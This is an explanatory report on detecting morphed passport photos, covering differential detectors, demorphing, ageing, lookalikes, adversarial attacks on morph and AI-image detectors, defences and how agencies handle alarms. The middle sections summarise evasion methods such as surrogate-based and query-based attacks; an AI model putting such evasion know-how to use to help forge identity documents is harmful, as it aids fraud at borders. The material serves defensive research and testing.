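Changing the morphing tool used for training changed the equal error rate (EER) on any given tool's morphs by less than one percentage point. In the single-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same kind of change could shift the EER by more than 20 points.

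The detector's EER was almost twice as high on morphs from FaceFusion and UBO-Morpher as on morphs from the other two tools, whichever tool it had trained on. Both tools cover flawed areas around the face with parts of one contributor's original photo. Scherhag and colleagues note that in their test this was the criminal's photo, which probably made the morph resemble the criminal more.

All four tools blend landmarks, so the experiment can't show how well the detector transfers to GAN or diffusion morphs. NIST's hidden tests cover a wider range of tools, where the best differential detectors catch 72% to 90% of morphs. The Darmstadt detector that stood out in NIST's 2020 test was a version of this one, trained on morphs from all four tools.

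The choice of face recognition network mattered much more than the choice of training tool. On FRGC, the same method had EERs of 10% to 17% with vectors from Eyedea, a commercial product, and 20% to 27% with vectors from FaceNet, an older network. Detectors that instead compared the texture of the two photos performed close to chance. A detector therefore needs a good way of measuring identity as well as a second photo.

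Scherhag and colleagues found that printing the document photos on a photo-lab printer, scanning them and compressing them to 15 kilobytes had little effect. With ArcFace, the EER on FRGC stayed between 6.0% and 7.7% for every combination of processed and unprocessed photos in training and testing.

*Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images* (2021) uses an anomaly detector instead of a two-class classifier. It flags any pair of vectors that doesn't look like it came from two ordinary photos of one person. The method should also catch people who use make-up to impersonate someone, since this changes the apparent identity. It is not suited to detecting a printed photo or a replayed video held up to the camera, because the face may match perfectly.

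### Subtracting the live face

Demorphing is another way to use the trusted photo. It tries to remove the person at the gate from the document photo and see who is left. In the toy example, this takes one line:

√2·m − c = a.

If the document photo is genuine, its vector is c, and the same subtraction leaves √2·c − c = 0.41c. This vector is shorter but points in the same direction, so it still represents the same person. Face recognition then compares the result with the live face, and a low score means the photo was probably a morph.

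Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni's original method did the subtraction on the pictures themselves. Differences in pose and lighting make this messy, and it often leaves visible flaws. SFDemorpher, the system by Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, generates a new face instead:

1. A network converts the document photo and the live photo into detailed grids of features. Earlier GAN-based demorphers used a much shorter code, which lost some of the information about identity.
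2. One module combines the two grids, while another works directly on the two photos. A third module merges their results.
3. StyleGAN turns the merged features into a picture of a face.
4. AdaFace compares this picture with the live photo.

The training alternates between genuine documents and morphs. For a genuine document, the correct output is the document photo itself. For a morph, it is the accomplice's original photo, and a penalty discourages any remaining resemblance to the criminal. If s is the similarity between the output and the criminal's live photo, the penalty is

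max(0, s + 0.5).

It reaches zero only when s falls to −0.5, so training pushes the output to resemble the criminal less than an unrelated person normally would.

Most earlier demorphers were trained only on morphs, although nearly all documents at a real gate are genuine. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested two versions of one such system, StyleDemorpher. Its reconstructions of genuine photos averaged only 0.64 to 0.70 in similarity to the originals, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for SFDemorpher.

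Training on genuine documents requires a passport-style photo and a live picture of each person, and few public collections have both. About 80% of SFDemorpher's training material therefore came from a collection that has both pictures for 14,889 computer-generated people. The rest came from photographs of 1,653 real people. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers made the morphs with one landmark tool and one StyleGAN tool, pairing some people at random and others with lookalikes.

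### At the gate and at the passport office

Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested SFDemorpher on three collections with 365 real people in total, none of whom were in the training data. The morphs came from 13 tools, only one of which they had used for training. The table compares SFDemorpher's EERs with those of plain AdaFace matching, which treats low similarity as a sign of a morph, and of ACIdA, a detector that combines identity with traces of morphing.

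| Who presents the morph | Test photographs | Plain AdaFace | ACIdA | SFDemorpher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, at a gate | FRLL, 102 people | 0.08% | 0.98% | 0.08% |
| Criminal, at a gate | HNU-FM, 63 people | 0.74% | 2.07% | 0.27% |
| Criminal, at a gate | FEI, 200 people | 0.20% | 2.25% | 0.25% |
| Accomplice, at a passport office | FEI, 200 people | 11.88% | 10.50% | 5.33% |

In the gate tests, demorphing hardly improved on plain matching with a well-chosen threshold, but it made the choice of threshold matter less. On FRLL, it widened the gap between the scores of genuine photos and morphs from 0.45 to 0.74, and the average morph scored well below AdaFace's ordinary matching threshold.

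The error rates are far lower than in NIST's hidden tests. They also understate the errors to expect at a border, because the "live" photos in the FRLL test are studio portraits of the same people smiling.

A passport office faces a harder problem because the person at the counter is the accomplice, whose face often dominates the morph. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2024) compared four differential methods and found that all performed worse as the live person and the document photo became more alike. It also introduced ACIdA, which first estimates the type of attempt and then weights identity evidence and morphing traces accordingly. The traces may help when the identity evidence is weak, but they also bring back some dependence on the tool used to make the morph.

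The FEI morphs are especially difficult at the passport office because they place the blended inner face inside the accomplice's own hair, ears and head outline, leaving nothing of the criminal's outer face to recover. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers left this situation out of training because it made training unstable. SFDemorpher still did better than the other methods, but it flagged 21% of genuine photos when the threshold was set to miss 1% of morphs. If the office accepts missing 10% of morphs, the false alarm rate drops to 2.25%.

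SFDemorpher also produces a picture that an officer can look at. At a gate, in most tests, this picture resembled the hidden accomplice more than the morph did. At the passport office, its average similarity to the hidden criminal was 0.44 to 0.54, depending on the tool, only slightly above the untouched morph's 0.41 to 0.50. An investigator should treat the picture only as a rough lead.

Of the 13 tools, the only one that Ismayilov and Spreeuwers describe as based on deep learning is the StyleGAN tool they also used for training, so the results provide little evidence about new GAN tools or diffusion morphs. Leaving out either of the two tools used for training increased errors in the passport office test, so the choice of training morphs still matters to some extent.

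SFDemorpher depends heavily on the face recognition network that makes the final comparison. Replacing AdaFace with ArcFace raised the EER in the passport office test from 5.33% to 12.3%, which is worse than ACIdA's. Simulated printing and scanning raised it only to 6.73%, and training entirely on synthetic people gave 7.53%. The 5.33% may be slightly too low, because it comes from training with 80% synthetic data, the share that did best on this same test set.

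### Poor live pictures and video

Anything that moves the live photo's vector away from the document photo's can look like a second person. When Scherhag and colleagues tested their detector on FRGC, it gave some honest people scores close to 1, the score that most strongly indicates a morph. In the examples shown, these people had a strong facial expression or were wearing something on their head. Moving the threshold hardly helps in these cases, because the detector scores them as high as real morphs.

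Low image quality can have a similar effect. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) describes a detector built on MagFace, a network that produces longer vectors for higher-quality images. A blurred live photo has a shorter vector, which increases its difference from the document photo even if both show the same person. This may partly explain why the Darmstadt detector raised so many false alarms in NIST's webcam test.

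Some border gates record short videos, which could reduce this problem. A turned head or blur affects only some frames, while the second identity in a morphed document is present in every comparison. A video-based detector can ignore the worst frames or give them less weight. But extra frames also give the criminal more chances to match the document if the gate needs only one successful comparison.

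*Every Frame You Take* (Di Domenico, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) summarises a competition for such detectors held by the International Joint Conference on Biometrics in 2026. The organisers tested the software on videos withheld from entrants, which showed real and computer-generated people, some looking into the camera and others turning their heads. Biometric Update reported 24 valid submissions and "promising" results, but gave no error rates. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna said larger datasets were still needed.

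Teams could submit as often as they liked and see their scores on the hidden videos. This makes it easier to tune a detector to the test than on the Bologna platform, which has a 15-day wait, so even a good score would need to be confirmed on new recordings.

### Ageing

Video can't correct for ageing, because every frame shows the same older face. A passport is often valid for ten years, and an honest traveller's similarity to the photo tends to fall over that time. If the similarity fell to 0.71, that score alone could not distinguish the traveller from the criminal in the toy example. A classifier might learn which changes are typical of ageing, but only from photographs of the same person taken many years apart.

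Scherhag and colleagues had no such photographs, because FERET covers three years and FRGC two. They argue that large age gaps would mainly affect honest travellers, since an attacker would use recent photos. This is true when the passport is new, but the attacker can keep using it until it expires.

Ageing does little to stop a morphing attack during the first few years. *On the Influence of Ageing on Face Morph Attacks* (Venkatesh, Raja and colleagues, 2020) compared morphs with later photographs of both contributors. After one to two years, 95% of morphs that blended the two faces equally still matched both people on one commercial system, and 57% did on another. In a second group, photographed after two to five years, the rates were 94% and 51%. The study's five morph detectors examined only the document photo, so the experiment doesn't show how ageing affects differential detection.

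Old passports will probably trigger more false alarms. An agency could loosen its rules to accommodate them, but it would then miss more morphs. A threshold that depends on the photo's age would at least confine the extra misses to older documents, though to set it the agency would need data on genuine travellers over the full ten years.

### Siblings, twins and other lookalikes

Lookalikes cause the opposite problem, because they make the second person harder to detect. If the two contributors' vectors have a similarity of k, an even blend has a similarity to each of

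√((1 + k)/2).

For unrelated people, k is about 0 and the result is 0.71. The result rises to 0.82 when k is 0.33, roughly AdaFace's matching threshold. When k is 0.6, it is 0.89, almost the same as the average for two genuine photos of one person in the FRLL test. The errors that Scherhag and colleagues found on FERET fit this pattern. Their detector mostly missed good morphs that closely resembled the live photo, and often scored them near 0, as if they were clearly genuine.

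Ngan and Grother expect morphs of same-sex siblings and twins to be even harder to detect than morphs of other similar people. *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) introduced a set of morphs of lookalikes and identical twins, but used it to study how easily these morphs fool face recognition, not how often morph detectors catch them.

If two people look similar enough, they don't need a morph. The criminal can use the accomplice's ordinary passport. Morph detection can't prevent this because the photo contains no second identity, and neither can face recognition if its threshold is low enough to accept the lookalike.

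Most criminals can't recruit a twin, so a differential detector still makes the attack harder by forcing them to find an accomplice who looks more like them. But the detector can't help an office that has no trusted photo of a first-time applicant.

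## Attackers who adapt to the detector

A criminal who can't recruit a lookalike can still try altering an ordinary morph until it passes the detector. How well this works depends largely on how much access they have to the detector.

| Access | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| None | Find a change that fools a similar detector and hope it also fools the real one |
| Yes-or-no answers | Submit variants and keep one that passes |
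| Scores | See whether each change helped, even while the detector still raises an alarm |
| The full model | Calculate how every pixel affects the score and change the pixels accordingly |

Technical papers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has the full detector model and "black-box" otherwise. A black-box attacker can therefore have the detector score thousands of attempts or have no contact with it at all. An attacker without access to the detector develops the attack against a substitute, called a surrogate.

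A test on an unseen generator says little about any of these attackers. The designers of a new morphing tool want realistic faces that match both people. Their morphs may happen to lack the traces a detector looks for, but nobody chose them for that reason. An adaptive attacker searches for the picture that the detector handles worst. If f(x) is the detector's score for a morph x and τ is the threshold, a test on an unseen generator measures

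the share of morphs x with f(x) < τ.

Against an adaptive attacker, the relevant number is

the share of morphs x for which f(x + δ) < τ for at least one allowed change δ.

A change is allowed if the picture still looks right and still matches both people. The second share can't be lower than the first, because the attacker may also leave the picture unchanged. It can be 100% even when the first is close to zero.

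Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a detector trained on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN. The detector also worked on fakes from ten other generators, with an AUC of about 0.95. When Carlini and Farid used full access to the detector to alter the fakes, the AUC fell to 0.0005.

### Trial and error against a visa app

People already use trial and error against automated identity checks. Some travellers apply for Australian visas on their phones, using an app from the Department of Home Affairs. The app photographs the applicant and the passport, and checks the picture quality and whether a live person is in front of the camera. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes attempts to defeat these checks and ranks them by the skill and tools they require.

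The attempts Prince calls trivial include photographing a picture on a screen. Some people kept changing the camera angle, which he describes as hill climbing, or making a small change, keeping it if the result improves, and trying again. Simple attempts used everyday tools to replace the background or add a moustache. Sophisticated attempts involved suspected morphs and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer.

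Each suspected morph set the inner part of a traveller's face into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Whenever either original picture had glasses, the morph had thin metal frames with the lower part missing. These repeated details suggest that one tool made the whole batch. Prince sees signs of generative AI but adds that "lacking ground truth we cannot be certain".

The department suspects that travel and immigration agents were behind most of the cases in which no live picture was taken, so many of the travellers may have been applying under their real names. None of the checks was a morph detector, and Prince gives no success rates. But the cases show that people adapt to an automated check when they can try again with almost no trouble. Retrying is easier with an app at home than at a passport counter.

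### Attacks on morph detectors

Many papers on morphing attacks optimise their morphs against face recognition only. In *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) average the face vectors of two people and generate a picture from the result. They test the attack in white-box and black-box settings, but these terms refer to the attacker's access to the face recognition network.

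The diffusion tool Greedy-DiM belongs in the same group, because its designers measured how detectable the morphs were only after making them. *Greedy-DiM* (2024) reports that a single-image detector needed training on morphs from a similar process to catch them consistently. Some detectors' high error rates on Greedy-DiM morphs are therefore a problem of unseen generators. Someone who also optimised the morphs against the detector could presumably evade it more often.

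O'Haire, Soleymani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Perturbed Wavelet-based Morphed Face Generation*, optimised against a detector. They trained a neural network on 4,000 morphs until it detected morphs almost perfectly, then used their full access to the network to alter new morphs, which took about two seconds each. The altered morphs scored above 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the unaltered ones.

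The detector's AUC on the altered morphs was 0.67 for faces from FRGC, 0.24 for FERET and 0.02 for FRLL. On FRLL, the detector nearly always scored the altered morphs as more genuine than the genuine photos. The attack was weaker on collections with larger photographs. Shrinking the pictures to the detector's input size may have removed some of the alterations, though three collections are too few to be sure.

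These results come from one detector, which the attackers built themselves. Because they tested face recognition separately, the share of altered morphs that would get past both the detector and a border gate is unknown. It could be much lower than the AUCs suggest, since the attackers consider face recognition the step most likely to catch their morphs.

An attacker with less access did worse in an earlier experiment. Seibold, Samek and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications*, assumed that the attacker could test pictures on the detector without limit but could not look inside it. They trained a surrogate to imitate the detector and used it to alter morphs. Their best detector still caught about 91% of the altered morphs, even when the changes left a visible noise pattern.

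That detector was trained on partial morphs, in which only some of four regions (each eye, the nose and the mouth) came from a blended face. It first had to identify which regions were blended, which forced it to examine all four. A detector trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on the eyes. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary morphs, with equal error rates of 2.8% and 3.1% respectively, but when only one region was blended, the detector trained on partial morphs caught 87% and the ordinary one caught 20%. An attacker who knew that the ordinary detector relied on the eyes could try leaving them unblended, although a face with only the mouth blended would probably not match the second person in the morph at a gate.

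The 91% is encouraging but may be too high, because Seibold and colleagues used a simple attack that changes the picture in a single step. Stronger attacks repeat the calculation after each small change. Attacks built with small surrogate networks did not fool their detectors at all, and the attack began to work only when they switched to a larger, pretrained network. If they had tested only the small surrogates, all their detectors would have looked robust.

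Both studies attacked single-image detectors with digital files. If an office accepts paper photos, the alterations would also have to survive printing and scanning, though that process alone can disguise a morph. A differential detector is harder to fool, because the photo must hide the second person from the detector while still matching that person at the gate. But it isn't immune, because small changes to a picture can also fool face recognition networks.

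Neither NIST's test nor the Bologna platform includes an attacker who alters morphs in response to the detector under test. Their miss rates therefore understate how often detectors would miss morphs from such an attacker.

### Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

Researchers have tested detectors of AI-generated images against adaptive attackers far more often. With full access to a detector, Carlini and Farid changed each colour value by at most one step out of 255, which nobody can see. Changing 1% of the pixels this way made the detector classify half of the fakes as real. To make it classify half of the real photographs as fake, they had to change just under 7% of the pixels.

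Carlini and Farid found that the detector was roughly ten times as sensitive to small changes as a network that classifies ordinary objects. The most effective changes followed the grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspect that the detector had learned a difference in compression between the real and fake training images. If so, it relied on a shortcut, like the morph detectors that learned to recognize traces left by one tool or camera, but here an attacker exploited the shortcut deliberately.

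They also attacked the detector without any access to it, by altering fakes to fool a surrogate they had trained themselves. The surrogate was the weaker detector, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.96 for the target, but the altered fakes reduced the target's AUC to 0.22. Both detectors were trained on ProGAN images, so the attackers did know something useful about the target's training.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) examined how much the surrogate matters. They altered 24,000 real and AI-generated images to fool seven detectors at once, and published the altered images as a benchmark for testing other detectors. The table gives AUCs for changes of up to 16 steps out of 255 per colour value.

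| Detectors attacked to make the changes | Detectors tested | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested detector itself | Each of the seven | 0.73–0.99 | 0.00–0.05 |
| The other six | Each of the seven | 0.73–0.99 | 0.02–0.36 |
| All seven | Five recent detectors from other teams | 0.70–0.93 | 0.15–0.67 |
| All seven | Four simple classifiers on pretrained vision models | 0.82–0.89 | 0.65–0.75 |

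An attack developed on one detector worked well only on others of similar design. Changes that fooled one CLIP-based detector cut the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors by at least 78%, but cut the AUC of two detectors built on an older type of network by no more than 5.5%. Developing the attack on several designs at once removed most of this protection. Random noise of similar strength had much less effect, so the damage came mainly from the search for weak points.

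These figures overstate what an attacker could achieve unnoticed. At 16 steps, the changes are clearly measurable, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe them as imperceptible. They also altered the real images to look fake, which lowers the AUC further, but a criminal has no reason to alter other people's genuine photos and usually no opportunity to do so.

In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) limited the changes to 8 steps and gave the attacker no access to the target. Their strongest attack still reduced the average AUC of four detectors from 0.875 to about zero. Two of the detectors are based on CLIP and two on convolutional networks, so for each one, the other of the same type could serve as a surrogate. This may explain why the result is more extreme than those for the independent detectors in the table.

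Mavali and colleagues also simulated what happens to pictures on social media. After severe blurring, shrinking, compression and noise, the detectors' average AUC was 0.666 without an attack and 0.282 with the strongest one. The loss of quality weakened the attack, but the detectors were still not accurate enough to be useful. Eddoubi and colleagues found that moderate JPEG compression also made the attack they tested less effective against CLIP-based detectors, but made little difference for most others.

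Attackers can fool some detectors that need no training, even though such detectors can't pick up shortcuts from a set of fakes. One type passes a picture through the autoencoder of a known image generator. Pictures from that generator come back almost unchanged, whereas real photographs change more. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, altered fakes so that the autoencoder rebuilt them badly. Changes of 3 or 4 steps generally lowered the AUC of three such detectors to 0.5 or below.

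The attack often worked even when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. The test was small, with 300 fakes and 100 real photographs, but the weakness is easy to explain. These detectors can adapt quickly to a new generator because its autoencoder is public, which also lets an attacker download the most important part of the detector.

### How to run a fair adaptive test

Testing an attack against the detector alone can overstate the danger. A fair test runs the complete system, including any cropping, compression or printing before the detector and the face recognition after it. A morph attack should count as a success only if the same picture gets past the detector, looks acceptable to an examiner and matches both people whose faces were blended. O'Haire and colleagues tested the stages separately, so their results don't show how often a morph passes all three.

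The tester should fix the threshold on real photos before the attack begins, then report the miss rate at that threshold. Most of the studies above rely on AUC, which doesn't give that rate, but Carlini and Farid report one result at a fixed threshold. When the detector was set to flag 5% of real photos, a barely perceptible change reduced the share of fakes it caught to 0.1%.

Testers also need to state how many times the attacker may query the detector. *TIGA* (2026) introduces an attack on detectors of AI-generated images and compares it with older query-based attacks, each of which is allowed 1,000 queries per image. That might be realistic for an online service without query limits, but not for a passport office, where nobody can submit 1,000 applications. A sensible test for a passport office would allow the attacker unlimited work on surrogate detectors and then a single submission.

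Where attackers can retry, the result should be the share of attackers who eventually succeed. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading different ones needs ten attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each rejection should do better than that.

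A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because a better attack may exist. According to Carlini and Farid, almost all of the many defences proposed for image classifiers failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Testers therefore have to adapt their attacks to each defence and try several kinds. Eddoubi and colleagues treat failure on their benchmark as showing that a detector is not robust, but accept that a detector may pass and still be vulnerable to an attack aimed at it.

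Developers can at least say clearly which attackers they have considered, so that readers know what "robust" covers. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) presents a detector and limits its claims to attacks developed on surrogate models, attacks that regenerate the image, and ordinary loss of quality. It expressly excludes attackers who have the full model or optimise against the detector.

Morph detectors could be tested through a competition for attackers, as detectors of AI-generated faces have been. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses the benchmark from a 2025 competition in which entrants had to make detectors accept fake faces without spoiling image quality. NIST could run something similar, since its staff already have the developers' compiled software and can see its scores. NIST would have to keep the altered morphs secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

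### Defences

Adversarial training adds altered fakes, labeled as fake, to the detector's training data. As the detector improves, the developer attacks it again and trains it on the new fakes. Mavali and colleagues tested a related approach that takes less computation, replacing the vision model inside the detectors with a version of CLIP already trained to resist small changes. Under their strongest attack, this raised the AUC from zero to 0.757.

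That is a large improvement, but at 0.757 the detector still rates the real image as more likely to be fake in about one in four pairs of a real and a fake image. An office that can tolerate only a few false alarms would probably miss most of the altered fakes. The attacker in this test also had no access to the detector.

A detector that ignores all small differences between pixels would also miss many traces of morphing, because those traces are small differences too. The same problem affects randomised smoothing, which adds strong random noise to a picture before classifying it. The noise provably stops very small alterations from changing the result, but it could also hide the evidence that the picture is a morph. Training on Seibold and colleagues' partial morphs avoids this problem because the detector learns to use more of the face instead of ignoring fine detail.

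Combining detectors helps most when they rely on different evidence. Eddoubi and colleagues' results suggest that an attack developed on only a CLIP-based detector or only one of an older design would rarely fool both, though an attacker who suspects that both are in use can target both. In one of Demchenko and colleagues' tests, the alterations that hid a fake from one measurement made it stand out more on another, so using both weakened the attack. But they had not designed the attack to evade the second measurement, and an attacker who did might succeed.

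For morphs, a single-image detector and a differential detector complement each other, since the first looks for traces of the morphing tool and the second for a second person. But if each flags 1% of genuine photos and an alarm from either one counts, the office may have to handle false alarms on up to 2% of genuine photos.

Keeping a detector secret makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. In the table above, detectors from other teams lost less than those the attackers had access to, but two of the five still fell well below an AUC of 0.5. Commercial products, whose inner workings are secret, have also proved vulnerable. Eddoubi and colleagues tested two of them on 50 fakes. Sightengine caught 66% of the fakes before they were altered and none afterward, while HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%. Mavali and colleagues reduced HIVE's AUC from 0.989 to 0.766, and the company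 confirmed their findings.

An office that relies on keeping its detector secret is also at risk if the vendor sells the same detector to many other customers. A single leaked copy would let an attacker test morphs in private as many times as they like.

Limiting feedback hinders attackers who need to test photos against the real detector. An office can restrict the number of attempts, withhold the score and avoid saying which check a photo failed. It can also look for repeated submissions that differ only slightly, or for a recurring detail such as the yellow shirt in the Australian cases. These measures don't stop an attacker who prepares the morph on a surrogate and submits it once, but they prevent the attacker from checking beforehand whether the surrogate is similar enough to the real detector.

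Carlini and Farid argue that whichever side moves second, attacker or defender, has the advantage. Passport offices are better placed to move second than social media companies because they have more time. A fake picture online may do its damage within hours, before anyone can improve the detector, but a passport photo stays in use for years. An office that keeps the file can check it again with every new detector, so the attacker would need a morphed photo that also fools detectors that don't exist yet.

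All these defences leave the attacker in control of the photo. According to Ngan and Grother, trusted photo capture can significantly reduce the threat. If an official takes the photo, the applicant has no file to alter.

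## Acting on alarms in passport offices and at borders

An office that accepts photos from applicants has to decide what to do when its detector raises an alarm. If morphs are rare, nearly all alarms will be false, even with a good detector.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency checks 1,000,000 photos and 100 of them are morphs, which is an assumption because nobody knows the real number. A leading differential detector in NIST's tests catches about 72% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photos. It would catch about 72 of the morphs and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 140 would be for a morph.

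The table repeats the calculation for a detector that catches 40% of morphs with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the rate at which NIST now compares detectors. The 40% figure is generous for a single-image detector facing an unfamiliar morphing tool.

| Share of morphs caught | False alarm rate | Morphs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1% | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
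| 40% | 1% | 40 | 9,999 | 1 in 251 |
| 72% | 0.3% | 72 | 3,000 | 1 in 43 |
| 40% | 0.3% | 40 | 3,000 | 1 in 76 |

The last two rows are too optimistic, because a stricter threshold also reduces the number of morphs caught.

In general, if p is the share of photos that are morphs, d the share of morphs the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

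When morphs are this rare, the chance that an alarm is right is close to pd/f. Cutting the false alarm rate to a third therefore makes an alarm about three times as likely to be right. Better detection can't raise that chance nearly as much. Even if the detector caught all 100 morphs, only one alarm in 101 would be right at a 1% false alarm rate.

The European research project iMARS aimed for single-image detectors that flag fewer than 8% of genuine photos. Biometric Update reported that its partners had reached this target on every benchmark while missing at most 10% of morphs. In the example, a detector at these limits would catch 90 morphs and raise about 80,000 false alarms.

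Whether an office can accept one correct alarm in 140 depends on what each alarm requires of officers and applicants. If an officer needs ten minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time employee for a year. That seems manageable for a million applications. But if every alarm requires the applicant to come to the office, about 10,000 honest people have to make the trip for the agency to catch 72 morphs.

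### How common morphs are

Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and hard to measure without detection software. Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, told a 2025 workshop that the question of how common they are was "impossible to answer", according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

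Survey results differ widely on how often agencies find morphs. iMARS asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border authorities and ministries. According to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly because a person noticed something. Some agencies had recorded more than a hundred cases of other photo manipulation. In a survey at a NIST conference, however, 10 of 112 respondents reported more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another 6 reported at least 50. It is unclear what counted as an incident, or whether several respondents counted the same ones.

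The best-documented cases come from Slovenia. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022), they seem to have begun in 2020, when officials caught several passengers from one flight with morphed passports. The passengers had already passed through automated gates, and an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. They wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros. Christoph Busch's 2022 slides cite a Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months.

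In a question-and-answer log published by NIST (2022), Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry wrote that the group already had customers and looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them. He added that the police had confirmed that all the cases were morphs and had identified both the owners and the users of the passports.

This evidence doesn't show how common morphs are, because successful morphs go unnoticed. An agency that has found five may have received only five, or it may have received 500 and missed 99% of them. Detected cases also cluster where police are already looking, so the Ljubljana figure may partly reflect police attention there. Other cases, like the Australian visa photos that Prince described, are still only suspected.

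Counting alarms also won't tell an agency whether it is receiving morphs. The detector in the example would flag 1.000% of photos if there were no morphs and 1.007% if there were 100 in a million. No agency is likely to know its detector's false alarm rate precisely enough to notice that difference, so somebody has to investigate the alarms.

Mei Ngan of NIST suggested a way to do this in May 2026. According to Biometric Update, she said an agency could run a detector "behind the scenes" and investigate later whether the flagged photos were morphs. Nobody would have to wait at a gate, and staff could take a random sample if there were too many alarms to investigate. In the example, a sample of 1,000 alarms should contain about seven morphs. This would give the agency a minimum number of morphs but not the total, because the 28 that the detector missed would be among the 990,000 photos that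 raised no alarm.

The drawback is that people with morphed passports get through in the meantime. A passport office can still cancel the document, but a traveller who used it at a border may have left long before then.

### Choosing a threshold

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to risk. An agency that expects few morphs can set it high to keep false alarms few enough for its reviewers to handle. For example, an office with 4,000 applications a day and time for 20 reviews would need a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%.

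Ngan and Grother suggest a lower threshold where fraud is more likely. Their example is enrolment from home, where the agency can send anyone who triggers an alarm to enrol in person at an office. This works only if applicants can get to an office.

Automated gates already turn away some honest travellers because face recognition fails to match them, and a morph detector adds to their number. Ngan and Grother suggest that the agency could loosen the face recognition to compensate, although more impostors might then get through. That looks like a poor trade, because a looser match also admits criminals who contributed less to the morph, and such morphs are easier to get past a passport office. (A differential detector at the gate would, however, have a better chance of flagging them.)

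The guidance's examples for passport offices and gates rely on the agency's existing estimate of how common morphs are. An agency that is just starting has no such estimate, so it can only choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alarms for its reviewers, then adjust it as investigations find real morphs.

### What to do after an alarm

At NIST's 2022 conference, a participant asked how police officers could tell a false alarm from an attack, and the log shows no reply. Ngan and Grother's guidance of August 2025 offers one. After an alarm from a single-image detector, they recommend these steps:

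1. Look for visible flaws around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and for uneven skin.
2. If the photo arrived as a file, read its metadata, which may include the date, place, camera and software. An attacker may have left the name of a morphing tool there, though a careful one would remove it.
3. If the application is a renewal, compare the photo with all earlier photos of the applicant, using a differential detector, face recognition and a human examiner. Then search the whole photo database for similar faces.
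4. Reject the application, keep the documents as evidence and request a new photo from a trusted source, taken in person if possible.

Taken literally, the last step would apply to every alarm, so the office in the example would reject 9,999 honest applications. Ngan and Grother describe a more workable approach elsewhere in the guidance, where rejection is an option when several checks all point to a morph.

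At a border, officers can examine the traveller as well as the photo. The guidance recommends a separate inspection, where they look for differences in scars, moles and ear shape. They then take a new, high-quality picture of the traveller and compare it with the passport photo. If a blurred gate picture caused the alarm, the new one should match much better. If the match is still unusually poor and the passport is only a few years old, ageing is an unlikely explanation, and the passport photo may well be a morph.

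Fingerprints can settle some cases without anyone judging the photo. Some countries store them in the passport, often after taking them in person. Torkar reported that the fingerprints stored in the Slovenian passports matched the real owner's, which helped the police prosecute that person. The traveller's fingerprints would not have matched, so checking them at the gate would presumably have exposed the fraud.

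### Searching a database of old photos

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) tested how well a database search can reveal morphs. A genuine renewal photo should match the applicant's earlier photo very closely and everyone else's poorly. A morph matches the applicant less closely, and if the other person in the morph is also in the database, it matches that person fairly well too. They searched photos of 1.6 million people with eight face recognition programs and, for each program, trained a small neural network to recognise morphs from the two highest similarity scores.

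When the database held several earlier photos of each person, the best network caught 83% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 98% at a rate of 1%. In the example, the 0.1% rate would produce 83 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

Results were worse with only one earlier photo of the applicant and none of the second person. At the 0.1% rate, the best network caught 65% of morphs, and the other seven caught 6% to 29%. An agency therefore can't assume the search software it already owns will work as well as the best network.

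All the morphs came from one tool, and the networks had trained on morphs from that tool. The method relies on identity rather than traces of blending, so it may work on morphs from other tools, but Ngan and colleagues did not test this. The test with several earlier photos used only 7,808 genuine photos, so a 0.1% false alarm rate means about eight false alarms.

For first-time applicants, the method caught at most 0.2% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 0.1% when neither person in the morph was in the database, because such a morph looks like any other new applicant.

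### Checks that fail on the same photos

Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport agency could combine four checks on an application photo: a database search, face recognition against the applicant's earlier photos, a differential detector using those same photos, and a single-image detector. How much this helps depends on whether the checks make their errors on the same people.

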